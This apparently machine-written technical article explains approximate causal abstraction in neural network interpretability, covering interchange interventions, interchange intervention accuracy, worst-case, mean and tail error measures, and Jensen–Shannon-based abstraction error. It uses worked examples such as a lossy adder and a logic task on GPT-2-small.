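# Approximate causal abstraction: measuring how nearly a simple algorithm describes a neural network

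## What it means for an algorithm to describe a network exactly

A causal abstraction is a simple algorithm whose variables match parts of a more complicated system, so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the system. The idea is part of the general study of causation, and people have applied it to weather, brains and batteries. It has recently also become a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what computations a trained neural network carries out.

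Anyone who has a network's weights can follow every multiplication from input to output, but the resulting record doesn't give a person a description they can understand and use, such as "it adds the first two numbers, then adds the third". Causal abstraction gives a precise condition under which such a description is true of the network. Trained networks almost never meet this condition exactly, and approximate causal abstraction is the study of how nearly they meet it.

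### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of a small logic circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ. B2 is computed the same way from A3 and A4, and C from B1 and B2. Running the model means working forward from the inputs. For example, inputs 0, 0, 0, 1 give B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0.

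An intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values and computes the rest of the model as usual. Formally, it replaces each chosen variable's function with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on what normally determines it. In the run above, setting B2 to 1 changes C to 1, even though A3 and A4 still differ. No ordinary run of the circuit produces that combination of values, which is why interventions can distinguish two mechanisms with the same input-output behavior.

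A neural network is also a causal model. Each neuron is a variable, and its function computes its value by taking a weighted sum of the values of the neurons before it and applying a simple non-linear step. The network is the low-level model, and the algorithm proposed to explain it is the high-level model.

### Two routes to the same state

Comparing the two models requires an alignment, which matches parts of the network to variables of the algorithm and gives a rule for reading each variable's value. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a thirteen-neuron network, with weights chosen by hand, that implements the circuit above. Two neurons in its first hidden layer compute x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, with negative results replaced by zero, so the two neurons are equal only when x1 and x2 are. The alignment assigns this pair of neurons to B1 and reads B1 as 1 when they are equal. It assigns the next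 pair to B2 in the same way. The output neuron is slightly above zero when exactly one of the two input pairs is unequal, and zero otherwise, so the alignment reads C as 1 when the output is zero. Four neurons in the second hidden layer are unmapped variables, which match nothing in the circuit and are left out of the explanation as irrelevant.

Two maps follow from the alignment. The state map, τ, takes a full state of the network (a value for every neuron) to a full state of the algorithm. The intervention map, ω, takes an intervention on the network to an intervention on the algorithm: setting the first pair of hidden neurons to 1 and 0, for instance, becomes setting B1 to 0. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, and L_i for the network under intervention i. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

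τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. The left side intervenes in the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state. The right side translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe these as two distinct routes that have to end at the same place. In the thirteen-neuron network, take all inputs as 0 and set the first hidden pair to 1 and 0. The output rises just above zero, which translates to C = 0. On the other route B1 is 0, B2 is 1, and C is again 0.

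*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which introduced this kind of two-route definition, uses cholesterol to show how the condition can fail. Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments contradicted one another. The total is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease. A diet that raises either one raises the total, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect. A model that includes only the total therefore cannot be an abstraction of one that separates LDL from HDL.

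The definition has to restrict which interventions are permitted, because many interventions on a network have no translation, such as setting one neuron of a matched pair and leaving the other alone. Some high-level interventions also make little sense. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, ask what it would mean, under the ideal gas law, to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant. But a short list of permitted interventions combined with a freely chosen ω makes the definition too easy to satisfy. Beckers and Halpern give two models, one in which X2 copies X1 and one in which the two variables are unrelated. If ω may translate "set X1 to 1" as "set X1 and X2 both to 1", and the list permits only interventions of that kind, each model counts as a transformation of the other. They fixed this by deriving ω from τ, so that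 whoever proposes an explanation cannot adjust the two separately.

They also named the special case that interpretability researchers mostly use, constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable corresponds to a cluster of low-level variables, the clusters don't overlap, and any low-level variables outside them are left unmapped. The thirteen-neuron network is an example. In trained networks, the part that matches a high-level variable is often a direction in the space of a layer's activations, spread over many neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, first rewrite such a network in new coordinates, for instance by a rotation, and then apply the same definition.

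### One interchange intervention, step by step

It is easy to say which activations mean "B1 is 0" in a network of thirteen neurons, but in a trained layer of several hundred, nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations stands for which value. An interchange intervention (also called activation patching) avoids this problem by taking the pattern from another run of the same network. It runs the network on one input, the base, while setting a chosen internal part to the value it has when the network runs on a second input, the source.

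A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives a numerical example. A network correctly adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum (S1) at a location called L3 in the hidden layer, and then adds the third. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6.

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note S1, which is 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, where S1 would normally be 4, but set it to 9. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
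3. Run the network on the source and record the activation at L3.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite the activation at L3 with the recorded one, and let the rest of the network finish.
5. Compare the network's output with 14.

The correct answers for the two inputs are 9 and 15, so the network is unlikely to output 14 by accident. If it gave 15, L3 would seem to carry the whole sum, and if it still gave 9, L3 would seem not to matter, at least for this pair.

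A single match is only partial evidence that the algorithm describes the network exactly. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use the same task with digits from 0 to 9 and require the two outputs to agree for every choice of base and source, which gives a million ordered pairs from a thousand inputs. If the outputs agree for every pair, and the matching test succeeds for the part that holds the third number, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) state much the same condition but note that the original definition is slightly stricter. It covers any compatible pair of interventions, including ones that no swap produces, and requires the chosen part of the network to carry enough information to recover the variable's value.

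That last requirement can be tested on ordinary runs of the network. In this kind of analysis, those runs define the reading rule for an internal variable. The activation an input produces at the site (the chosen place in the network) stands for the value the algorithm computes on the same input. If two inputs produce the same activation but the algorithm assigns them different values, no reading rule exists and the abstraction fails.

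### The logic task

A slightly richer example shows how a wrong hypothesis can pass many swaps. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 12 layers and about 117 million parameters, to judge a logical formula over six tokens, t0 to t5. Three basic facts go into it:

- o1 is true if t2 and t4 differ.
- o2 is true if t0 and t5 differ.
- o3 is true if t1 and t3 are the same.

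The variables o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time. The model has to output o5 = (o1 AND o2) OR o3, and we write o4 for o1 AND o2. The trained model answers 99.7% of test inputs correctly. It was trained only on inputs and answers, so it could have learned a different method, such as computing (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3), which gives the same answer on every input.

Suppose someone proposes that a certain site in the network holds o5. Replacing that site's activation on the base input with its activation on the source input should then make the network output the source's o5, whatever the base was. But if the site holds only o3, and o4 travels through the network by another path, the network will combine the source's o3 with the base's o4 after the swap.

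| Base: o1, o2, o3 | Source: o1, o2, o3 | Output predicted if the site holds o5 | Actual output, since the site holds only o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, false, false | false, true, true | true | (true AND false) OR true = true |
| true, true, true | false, true, false | false | (true AND true) OR false = true |

The first swap agrees with the hypothesis. Since o4 is false in both inputs, o5 and o3 have the same value in each, so a site that holds one behaves the same as a site that holds the other. The second swap contradicts the hypothesis because o4 is true in the base input, which keeps the output true whatever value comes from the source.

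The prediction differs from the output exactly when the source's o3 is false and the two inputs differ in o4. For pairs drawn independently, the first condition has probability 1/2 and the second 3/8, so 3 in 16 swaps fail and 13 in 16 succeed. This pass rate is high even though the claim is false. When o3 is false, o5 can be either true or false, so the value at such a site doesn't determine o5. Li and colleagues found a site much like this one in their trained model.

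### Why exact equality is too strict

The second row of the table is decisive under the exact definition, because the equality has to hold for every permitted intervention and one failed pair refutes it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call exact abstraction an "all-or-nothing" notion. It can be achieved when a person picks the weights. They built a larger relative of the thirteen-neuron network, which compares pairs of shapes, and wrote code to check its 81 possible inputs, the 81² swaps for each of its two internal variables and the 81³ swaps of both variables at once. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

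Training does not produce an exact match between the algorithm and the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues did not expect one on real problems, partly because training is approximate and varies from run to run. A network that has learned roughly the right computation will still have some inputs for which a swap puts an activation on the wrong side of a threshold.

The other reason they gave is that networks make mistakes at the task itself. Their best model, a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, got about 88% of test examples right. Such mistakes count against exactness because, when base and source are the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the equality holds only if network and algorithm give the same answer. So the 3 in 1,000 test inputs that the logic model gets wrong are enough to rule out an exact match with any algorithm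 that computes o5 correctly, however well it describes the rest of the network's behaviour. Both groups of researchers therefore drop the inputs that the network gets wrong before they test an explanation. This separates failures of the explanation from failures of the network, but it also limits the claim to the remaining inputs.

A definition this strict also does not distinguish an algorithm that fails for one pair in a million from one that fails for half of them. Other sciences do use inexact descriptions, and Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful for predicting and controlling them. Researchers usually cannot confirm exactness by testing, because tests cover only a sample. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables inside networks, notes that a high score supports the proposed match on the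 evaluated pairs but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

Researchers instead want an abstraction error, a number that is zero when the abstraction is exact and grows as it gets worse. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a general definition of a graded score that leaves three choices open, and anyone who reports a score has made them, knowingly or not. They are how to measure a single disagreement (as right or wrong, for example, or as the distance between two sets of output probabilities), which interventions to count and how often to use each, and how to combine the results into one number. The most common score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output, so it measures each disagreement as right or wrong and takes the mean.

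The site that holds only o3 can be tested against the claim that it holds o5, with each result scored as right or wrong. Over independent pairs of inputs, the mean error is 3/16 and the worst-case error is 1. If o4 is false in every test input, both errors are 0. If the two inputs in every pair differ in o4, the mean error is 1/2.

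## Worst-case, average and tail error between two models

The two errors for the site that holds only o3, 3/16 and 1, come from the same network, the same hypothesis and the same pairs of inputs. They differ only in the aggregation, the rule that turns many single disagreements into one number. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a general formula that makes this rule explicit, along with the other choices behind a score:

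score = S[ Sim( τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)) ) ], with i drawn from P

Sim compares the final states of the two routes in the exact definition and returns a number. P is the distribution over interventions, limited to those that ω can translate. S is a statistic of the resulting numbers, such as their mean.

The definition based on Sim also includes a cutoff, η. If the score is above η, the algorithm is an "η-approximate abstraction" of the network. This works if Sim is a similarity, where higher is better. But the paper also describes Sim as a distance, and in its worked example it is one, so taken literally the rule would accept algorithms with large errors and reject more accurate ones. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reverses the inequality, as a distance requires. The expected distance must be at most η, and η = 0 gives the exact definition. Neither definition fixes a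 value for η, so users of the score have to decide how much error is acceptable.

### An adder that loses the carry

In the worked example, the low-level model adds two whole numbers. The high-level model also adds, but its variables take only multiples of ten, and τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. (The paper writes this rounding as %10, which in most programming languages means the remainder.) The paper assumes a uniform distribution over all whole numbers, which doesn't exist, so here each addend is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99.

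Suppose the addends are 17 and 25. The low-level model gives 42, which τ rounds down to 40. On the other route, the addends become 10 and 20, and the high-level model gives 30. The error is 10 because the high-level model omits the carry from 7 + 5. With 12 and 25 there is no carry, and both routes give 30. Of the 100 equally likely pairs of last digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so the error is 10 with probability 0.45 and otherwise 0.

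These two models agree exactly with probability 0.55 and differ by 10 with probability 0.45, so their maximum error is 10 and their mean error is 4.5. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues report the mean, although no run has an error of 4.5.

The choice of statistic also affects which explanation looks best. Here are two rivals to the original high-level model, one that always adds an extra 10 and one that always adds an extra 5:

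| High-level model's answer | Mean error | Maximum error | Exact agreement | Probability of an error of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the rounded addends | 4.5 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| That sum plus 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| That sum plus 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models have the same maximum error, although one is right more often. The original model has a lower mean error and higher exact agreement than the model that adds 5, which is never right. But the model that adds 5 has a lower maximum error and a lower probability of a large error. Strictly, it isn't a permitted model, because no low-level state translates to a sum ending in 5. The original is better for a person who needs the correct tens digit, and adding 5 is better for a person who can tolerate an error of 5 but not 10.

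### Interchange intervention accuracy as a special case

To get IIA from the general formula, let Sim be 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ, let P cover interchange interventions, and let S be the mean. The mean of a list of ones and zeros is the share of ones, which here is the IIA. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced the score for a single internal variable V and N possible inputs:

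IIA = (1/N²) × the number of pairs (b, s) for which H(b, with V from s) = κ(L(b, with Π(V) from s))

Here b is the base input, s is the source input, and Π(V) is the part of the network that the alignment matches to V. The function κ converts the network's output into an output of the algorithm, for example by picking the class with the highest probability. There are usually too many pairs of b and s to run all N², so researchers score a random sample.

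Their illustration is a network that computes AND. Its inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden neurons:

- h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
- h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

The network outputs true when h1 + h2 is greater than 1, which happens only when both inputs are true, so the network is right on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores x1 in V1 and x2 in V2 and computes V1 AND V2. The alignment matches h1 to V1 and h2 to V2.

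When the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, false), swapping in the source's value for V1 gives the algorithm true from the source and true from the base, so it outputs true. The network has h1 = 0.45 from the source and h2 = 0.5 from the base, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs false. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so the IIA is 81.25%.

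All six are near misses, with a sum of exactly 1 in four of them and 0.95 in the other two. IIA counts each as a complete failure, as it would if the sum were 0. A single training update toward the algorithm's answers raised the IIA to 100%. A network that nearly implements the algorithm can therefore have the same low IIA as one that does something else, so it's worth checking the underlying numbers before rejecting the algorithm.

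IIA also uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. Two algorithms with different internal steps therefore get the same score if they give the same outputs on the tested swaps.

The general formula also covers scores that involve no internal part of the network. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is simply the algorithm's accuracy in predicting the network's output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that another special case is the fidelity score of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs similar to a given one. A score can therefore be a legitimate "degree of approximate abstraction" without being evidence about mechanism, depending on which interventions P includes.

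### The largest error

Six years before that formula, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern based a theory of approximate abstraction on the maximum. They start from a metric, a distance between two states of a model that is zero only when the states are identical. One example squares the difference in each variable, weights it by that variable's importance, adds up the results and takes the square root.

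Their simplest case has two models, M and M′, with the same variables and the same permitted interventions but different equations. The distance between the models is

d_max(M, M′) = the maximum, over interventions i and contexts u, of d(M(u, i), M′(u, i))

A context sets everything the model takes from outside, such as an input, and M(u, i) is the state that results from running M in context u under intervention i. If d_max is at most α, the two models' predictions are never more than α apart.

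An algorithm and a network have different variables, so the definition for approximate abstraction needs τ and ω as well:

d_τ(L, H) = the minimum over context maps τ_U of the maximum, over i and u, of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

The running example is a climate model. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points across the equatorial Pacific. The high-level model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. For any map of wind speeds, one can compute the temperature at every point with the low-level model and then classify the result, or classify the winds first and use the high-level model to predict the temperature class. The maximum error is the largest distance between these two answers across all wind maps and contexts.

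The definition takes a minimum because the high-level model may have its own, coarser contexts, which must be matched to the low-level ones. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern think the choice of map doesn't matter much and use whichever one gives the smallest error. This is too lenient if a network's input counts as context. Suppose a network copies a single binary input to its output, and the proposed algorithm outputs the opposite of its input. Mapping the network's 0 to the algorithm's 1 and the network's 1 to the algorithm's 0 gives zero error. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prevent this by treating the input as an ordinary variable that τ translates.

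The main advantage of d_τ is its guarantee that if it is at most α, no permitted intervention in any context can produce an error above α. When α = 0, this is equivalent to exact abstraction. Such a guarantee is useful to anyone relying on an explanation in situations an adversary might choose. But d_τ is a maximum, so it is determined by the single worst case, however odd, and doesn't measure how common the error is. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern acknowledge that the point of an abstraction is often to leave out rare boundary cases, as when people apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium.

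The distance is also measured only after translation, so any detail that τ discards does not affect the error. In the adder, 19 + 19 is 38 and the high-level model gives 20. These differ by 18, but τ first rounds 38 down to 30, so the recorded error is 10.

### Averaging over contexts, and the tail

If the probability of each context is known, an average can replace part of the maximum. The next version in the paper is

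the maximum over i of the sum over u of Pr(u) × d(M(u, i), M′(u, i))

The average error is the expected error over contexts under the worst intervention. It suits a user who cares about the total error over many ordinary inputs. It doesn't distinguish many small errors from a few large ones. For example, the average is 1 whether the error is 1 in every context or 100 in one context out of a hundred and 0 in the rest.

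Some users do care about that difference, so the paper also has a tail version:

d_β(M, M′) = the maximum over i of Pr(the contexts u in which d(M(u, i), M′(u, i)) ≥ β)

d_β is a probability. If d_β is at most 0.05 for β = 10, then under every permitted intervention an error of 10 or more occurs in at most 5% of contexts. This measure suits cases where only large errors do harm, and β can be set to the smallest error that would lead to a wrong decision. Errors below β don't count, however close they are to it, and an error of 1,000β counts the same as an error of β. Both versions extend to models with different variables in the same way d_max extends to d_τ.

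Both versions still take the worst intervention, which makes them stricter than they may look. In the adder, suppose the addends are part of the context, the context map rounds each of them, and nobody intervenes. The expected error is then 4.5 and the probability of an error of 10 is 0.45, as before. But if the permitted interventions include setting one addend, the worst choice is a number ending in 9. A carry then happens unless the other addend ends in 0, so the expected error is 9 and the probability is 0.9. If the interventions can set both addends, setting both to 19 makes the expected error 10 and the probability 1. The results differ only because one or both addends have moved from the context, which the formula averages over, to the interventions, over which it takes the maximum.

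IIA usually averages over interventions as well as inputs, so it can be high even if one kind of intervention almost always fails. For example, an algorithm might have ten internal variables, with every swap succeeding for nine of them and nearly every swap failing for the tenth. If each variable is swapped equally often, the pooled IIA is about 90%. But the expected error under the worst intervention is close to 1, counting each disagreement as 1. Reporting IIA separately for each variable would reveal the failure.

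The mean is more popular than the maximum partly because it is easier to estimate from a sample. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the mean error, but the largest error in the sample is only a lower bound on the largest error overall. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean rather than the maximum for this reason.

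The mean limits the tail probability, which is the probability of a large error. If an error of at least β occurs with probability q, it contributes at least β × q to the mean, so q can't be more than the mean divided by β. For errors of at least 10 in the adder, the limit is 4.5/10 = 0.45, which is also the true probability because every nonzero error is exactly 10. The mean puts no useful limit on the maximum error, because an error of 1,000 in one run out of a million adds only 0.001 to the mean.

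A tail probability can also put a limit on how often the final answers differ. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on simplifying networks by replacing some of their parts, gives a bound for models that compute a score for each possible answer and choose the highest. The margin is the amount by which the network's highest score exceeds the next one. Suppose that no score in the simplified model is off by more than ε. The leading score can drop by ε at most and any other can rise by ε at most, so the leader stays in front if the margin is more than 2ε. This gives

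Pr(the answers differ) ≤ Pr(margin ≤ 2ε) + Pr(largest score error > ε)

For example, if 5% of swaps have a margin of 0.2 or less and 2% of swaps have some score off by more than 0.1, the answers differ in at most 7% of swaps, so the IIA is at least 93%. But a high IIA doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because large errors can leave every answer unchanged when margins are wide.

### Counting wrong edges

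A more traditional way to compare two causal models is to draw each as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and count the differences. The structural Hamming distance is the number of pairs of variables where an arrow is missing, extra or reversed in one graph compared with the other.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, showed that structural Hamming distance is a poor guide to what happens under interventions. Their true graph has two causes, X1 and X2, with an arrow from X1 to X2 and arrows from both to three effects, Y1, Y2 and Y3. One incorrect graph adds an arrow from Y1 to Y2, and another reverses the arrow between X1 and X2. Both are at a distance of 1 from the true graph. The extra arrow does no harm, because anyone who estimates its strength from enough data will find that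 it has no effect. But someone who uses the graph with the reversed arrow to estimate the effect of X2 on Y1 won't correct for X1, which influences both.

Their alternative, the structural intervention distance, counts the ordered pairs of variables for which using the graph can lead to a wrong prediction of how setting the first variable affects the second. It is 0 for the graph with the extra arrow and 8 for the graph with the reversed one. The distance is zero whenever the incorrect graph contains every arrow of the true one, however many extra arrows it has. That may be acceptable for predicting effects, but the distance does not reward simplicity, which is the reason for wanting an abstraction.

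Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern wanted to compare the effects of interventions too, but they give three reasons for not using this count:

- It considers only interventions on one variable at a time. Suppose Y is A OR B, both A and B are normally 1, and a rival model has Y always equal to 1. Setting A or B alone to 0 leaves Y at 1 in both models, and only setting both to 0 separates them.
- It records that two predictions differ but not by how much.
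- It requires both models to have the same variables, which rules out comparing an algorithm with a network.

### When the error splits into two parts

People often explain an inexact description in two steps. To get the ideal gas law, for instance, one can assume that the particles collide without friction (an approximation) and then replace their kinetic energies with a temperature (an abstraction). If every approximate abstraction split up like this, researchers could study each part separately. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern worked out when such a split is possible.

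The combined error is easiest to bound when the exact abstraction comes first. If H is an exact abstraction of L, and H′ is a simplified version of H whose predictions are always within α of H's, then H′ is an approximate abstraction of L with an error of at most α. This is because translating L's result gives exactly H's result, and the result of H′ is within α of H's.

When the approximation comes first, the error can grow. Suppose L′ is a simplified low-level model whose predictions are always within α of L's, and H is an exact abstraction of L′. The error of H as a description of L is then at most k × α, where

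k = the maximum, over i and u, of d_H(τ(L(u, i)), τ(L′(u, i))) / d_L(L(u, i), L′(u, i))

The numerator is the distance between the two results after translation, and the denominator is the distance before it, so k is the largest factor by which τ multiplies the distance between any two results.

The adder shows how much k can matter. One possible L′ rounds the addends down before adding them. Its answer is too low by the sum of their last digits, which is at most 18, so α = 18. After rounding, the error is 10 only if this shortfall is at least 10, so k = 1 and the bound is 18.

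Another L′ stays closer to the true sum. It adds correctly when there is no carry, and otherwise gives the largest number that still rounds down to the high-level model's answer. The largest gap is 9, for example for 19 and 19, where it gives 29 instead of 38, so α = 9. For 15 and 15 it gives 29 instead of 30, and rounding turns this gap of 1 into a gap of 10, so k = 10 and the bound is 90. The actual error is never more than 10 with either L′. The closer approximation has the worse guarantee because the bound multiplies the largest gap by the largest factor by which rounding widens a gap, and these occur on different inputs.

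The same thing can happen in a neural network. If an alignment sets a variable to 1 when an activation is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, activations of 0.499 and 0.501 translate to different values, so k is at least 500. Even if a simplified network has almost the same activations as the original, then, the same algorithm may not describe both.

Some approximate abstractions can't be split into an exact abstraction and an approximation of it. In one of the paper's counterexamples, X1 determines X2, and X2 determines X3. The high-level model groups X1 and X3 into one variable, Y1, and keeps X2 as another, Y2. Setting X1 and X3 changes X2, so in an exact abstraction Y2 would have to depend on Y1. Setting X2 changes X3, so Y1 would also have to depend on Y2. The framework doesn't allow such loops, so no choice of equations for Y1 and Y2 gives an exact abstraction for the original high-level model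 to approximate. An interpretability researcher could run into this problem by matching one high-level variable to parts of an early and a late layer, and another to a layer in between.

A different counterexample rules out the opposite order. The low-level model has three binary variables, A, B and C, all normally 0. The high-level variables record whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C, and in the high-level model neither pair ever differs. For this to be exactly right, the low-level model would have to be revised so that setting A also changes B and setting B also changes A, which is another loop.

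For constructive abstractions, where each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, an algorithm can always efficiently find a low-level model L′ that has the same variables as L and that H abstracts exactly. The algorithm runs H under each intervention, picks a low-level state that translates to the result, and writes equations for L′ that produce that state.

The theorem doesn't limit how far L′ is from L. The construction works just as well for an algorithm that gets almost every intervention wrong, because L′ takes its behavior from the algorithm. A split is therefore useful evidence that an explanation is good only if L′ is also close to the real network and k is small.

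### Who chooses the distance

All of these errors except exact agreement depend on a distance that the modeler picks. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) concede that this lets people concentrate on the aspects of a model that interest them, but they make two objections. First, a person has to decide how important the high-level variables are before finding out whether those variables are any good. Second, choosing a sensible distance requires knowing what the model is for, and someone who knows that can just test how well the model does the job. Someone who doesn't know needs a measure of general resemblance, and for this they propose using information theory to compare probability distributions.

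Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had taken the opposite view, deliberately leaving the choice of distance open because they hold that it depends on the application. One researcher may care about a model's predictions of height but not gender, while another may care about gender but not height, and each can weight the distance accordingly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues agree, and suggest that for safety reasons people might need a perfectly faithful explanation on some kinds of input but accept a less faithful one on others.

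For neural networks, testing the model on the job still requires a measure of error. The extracted algorithm's job is to predict what the network will do, including after a change to its internals, rather than to add numbers or judge logical formulas. Testing it on the job therefore means comparing its predictions with what the network does.

The objection about order is harder to answer. If the adder's high-level variables count tens instead of units, the mean error falls from 4.5 to 0.45 and the maximum from 10 to 1, although nothing about the models has changed. A cutoff η can therefore be interpreted only if the units and weights are given. If a variable's weight is set to zero, states that differ only in that variable have distance zero, so the distance is no longer a metric and an error of zero no longer implies an exact abstraction. IIA is an extreme case because it gives zero weight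 to everything except the output.

Exact agreement depends on the algorithm's level of detail, though not on the units. If a high-level algorithm for addition has only one possible output, "a number", it agrees perfectly with the network and has zero error under any distance. So a score is informative only if the algorithm makes predictions that could have been wrong.

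## Comparing distributions, and adding errors along a chain

Many models give probabilities instead of a single answer. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a medical model might give the probability that a smoker develops cancer. For these models, each of the two routes ends in a probability distribution, so the score has to measure how much the two distributions differ.

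Much of the work on this problem uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is easiest to understand as a guessing game. Someone flips a fair coin, draws an outcome from distribution p if it lands heads and from q if it lands tails, and shows a player the outcome but not the coin. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that the outcome gives about the coin. It is zero if p and q are identical, and it is largest if they have no outcomes in common, since every outcome then gives the coin away. The distance is the square root of the divergence:

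d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/m(x)) + ½ Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/m(x)) ), where m = (p + q)/2

Suppose one route gives a probability of 0.9 for "yes" and the other gives 0.8. Then m is 0.85 for "yes" and 0.15 for "no". The first sum is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.85) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) = 0.0109, and the second is 0.0090. Their average is about 0.0100, and the distance is its square root, about 0.10. With logarithms to base 2 it would be 0.12. The largest possible distance is 0.83 with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2, so a reported distance is hard to interpret without the base. All the distances below use natural logarithms.

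### The worst interventional question

Eigil Rischel proposed an abstraction error based on this distance in a 2020 master's thesis. Each interventional question concerns how one group of high-level variables, Y, is distributed after someone sets another group, X. The error for a question is the largest distance, across all settings of X, between the answers from the two routes. The overall error is the largest error for any question. In *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023), Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues minimized this error to relate experiments on battery coatings from labs in France and the UK.

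*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) gives a smaller example. Its low-level model has three yes-or-no variables: environmental stress, smoking and cancer. Stress affects 20% of people. The cancer rate among non-smokers is 10% without stress and 20% with it, and among smokers it is 60% and 70%. If an intervention stops everyone from smoking, the cancer rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. If it makes everyone smoke, the rate is 62%.

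The high-level model leaves out stress and gives cancer rates of 20% and 70%. The distance between 12% and 20% is 0.077, and the distance between 62% and 70% is 0.060. The overall error is the larger of these, 0.077. The paper's appendix defines the distance without the square root, which would give 0.006, but the paper's reported figure includes the root. Both predictions are off by eight percentage points, but the first gives a larger distance because the Jensen–Shannon distance is more sensitive to differences near 0% and 100%.

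If both models are deterministic and the intervention fixes the whole input, each route gives one answer with certainty. The distance is then 0 if the answers match and 0.83 if they don't, which is right-or-wrong scoring, as in IIA. A single failed swap brings the overall error to 0.83. Using the network's output probabilities makes the distance more informative. For example, if the algorithm is certain of an answer and the network gives that answer a probability of 0.9, the result counts as a match under IIA, but the distance is 0.19.

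This approach partly answers Rischel and Weichwald's objection to metrics on newly invented variables, because the Jensen–Shannon distance needs no weights or units. Expressing the adder's output in tens instead of ones would not change the distance. But the distance also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the correct answer is 40, a confident answer of 30 and a confident answer of 1,000 score equally badly. People still have to decide which outcomes to treat as different.

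### Why the errors add

People often simplify a model in several steps. They might replace a detailed model L with a smaller model M, and later replace M with an even simpler model H. Rischel and Weichwald argue that the error of the whole chain should be no larger than the sum of the errors of its steps. Otherwise, people would learn little about H by checking M against L.

A common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, fails this test. It is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) when outcomes come from p. In the paper's example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes one air conditioner's influence, and the second removes the other's. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the KL divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature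 above the lowest value, and the final model gives about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its equations give 1.2%.) The paper also shows that each step's divergence can be arbitrarily small while the total is arbitrarily large. The Jensen–Shannon distances for the same steps are 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, less than their sum of 0.42.

The errors can be added because the Jensen–Shannon distance has two properties. It obeys the triangle inequality, so going from p to q directly is never longer than going through a third distribution. It also never grows when both distributions go through the same processing, because a player in the guessing game who sees only a processed version of the outcome can't know more about the coin than one who sees the outcome itself.

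For a single question, let P be H's answer, Q be M's answer translated into H's variables, and R be L's answer translated first into M's variables and then into H's.

1. By the triangle inequality, d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R).
2. The distance d(P, Q) is the disagreement between M and H on this question, so it is at most the error of the second step.
3. Q and R come from applying the same translation to two distributions over M's variables. Translation can't increase their distance, so d(Q, R) is at most the error of the first step.
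4. The total for this question is therefore at most the sum of the two errors. Since this is true of every question, it is true of the worst one.

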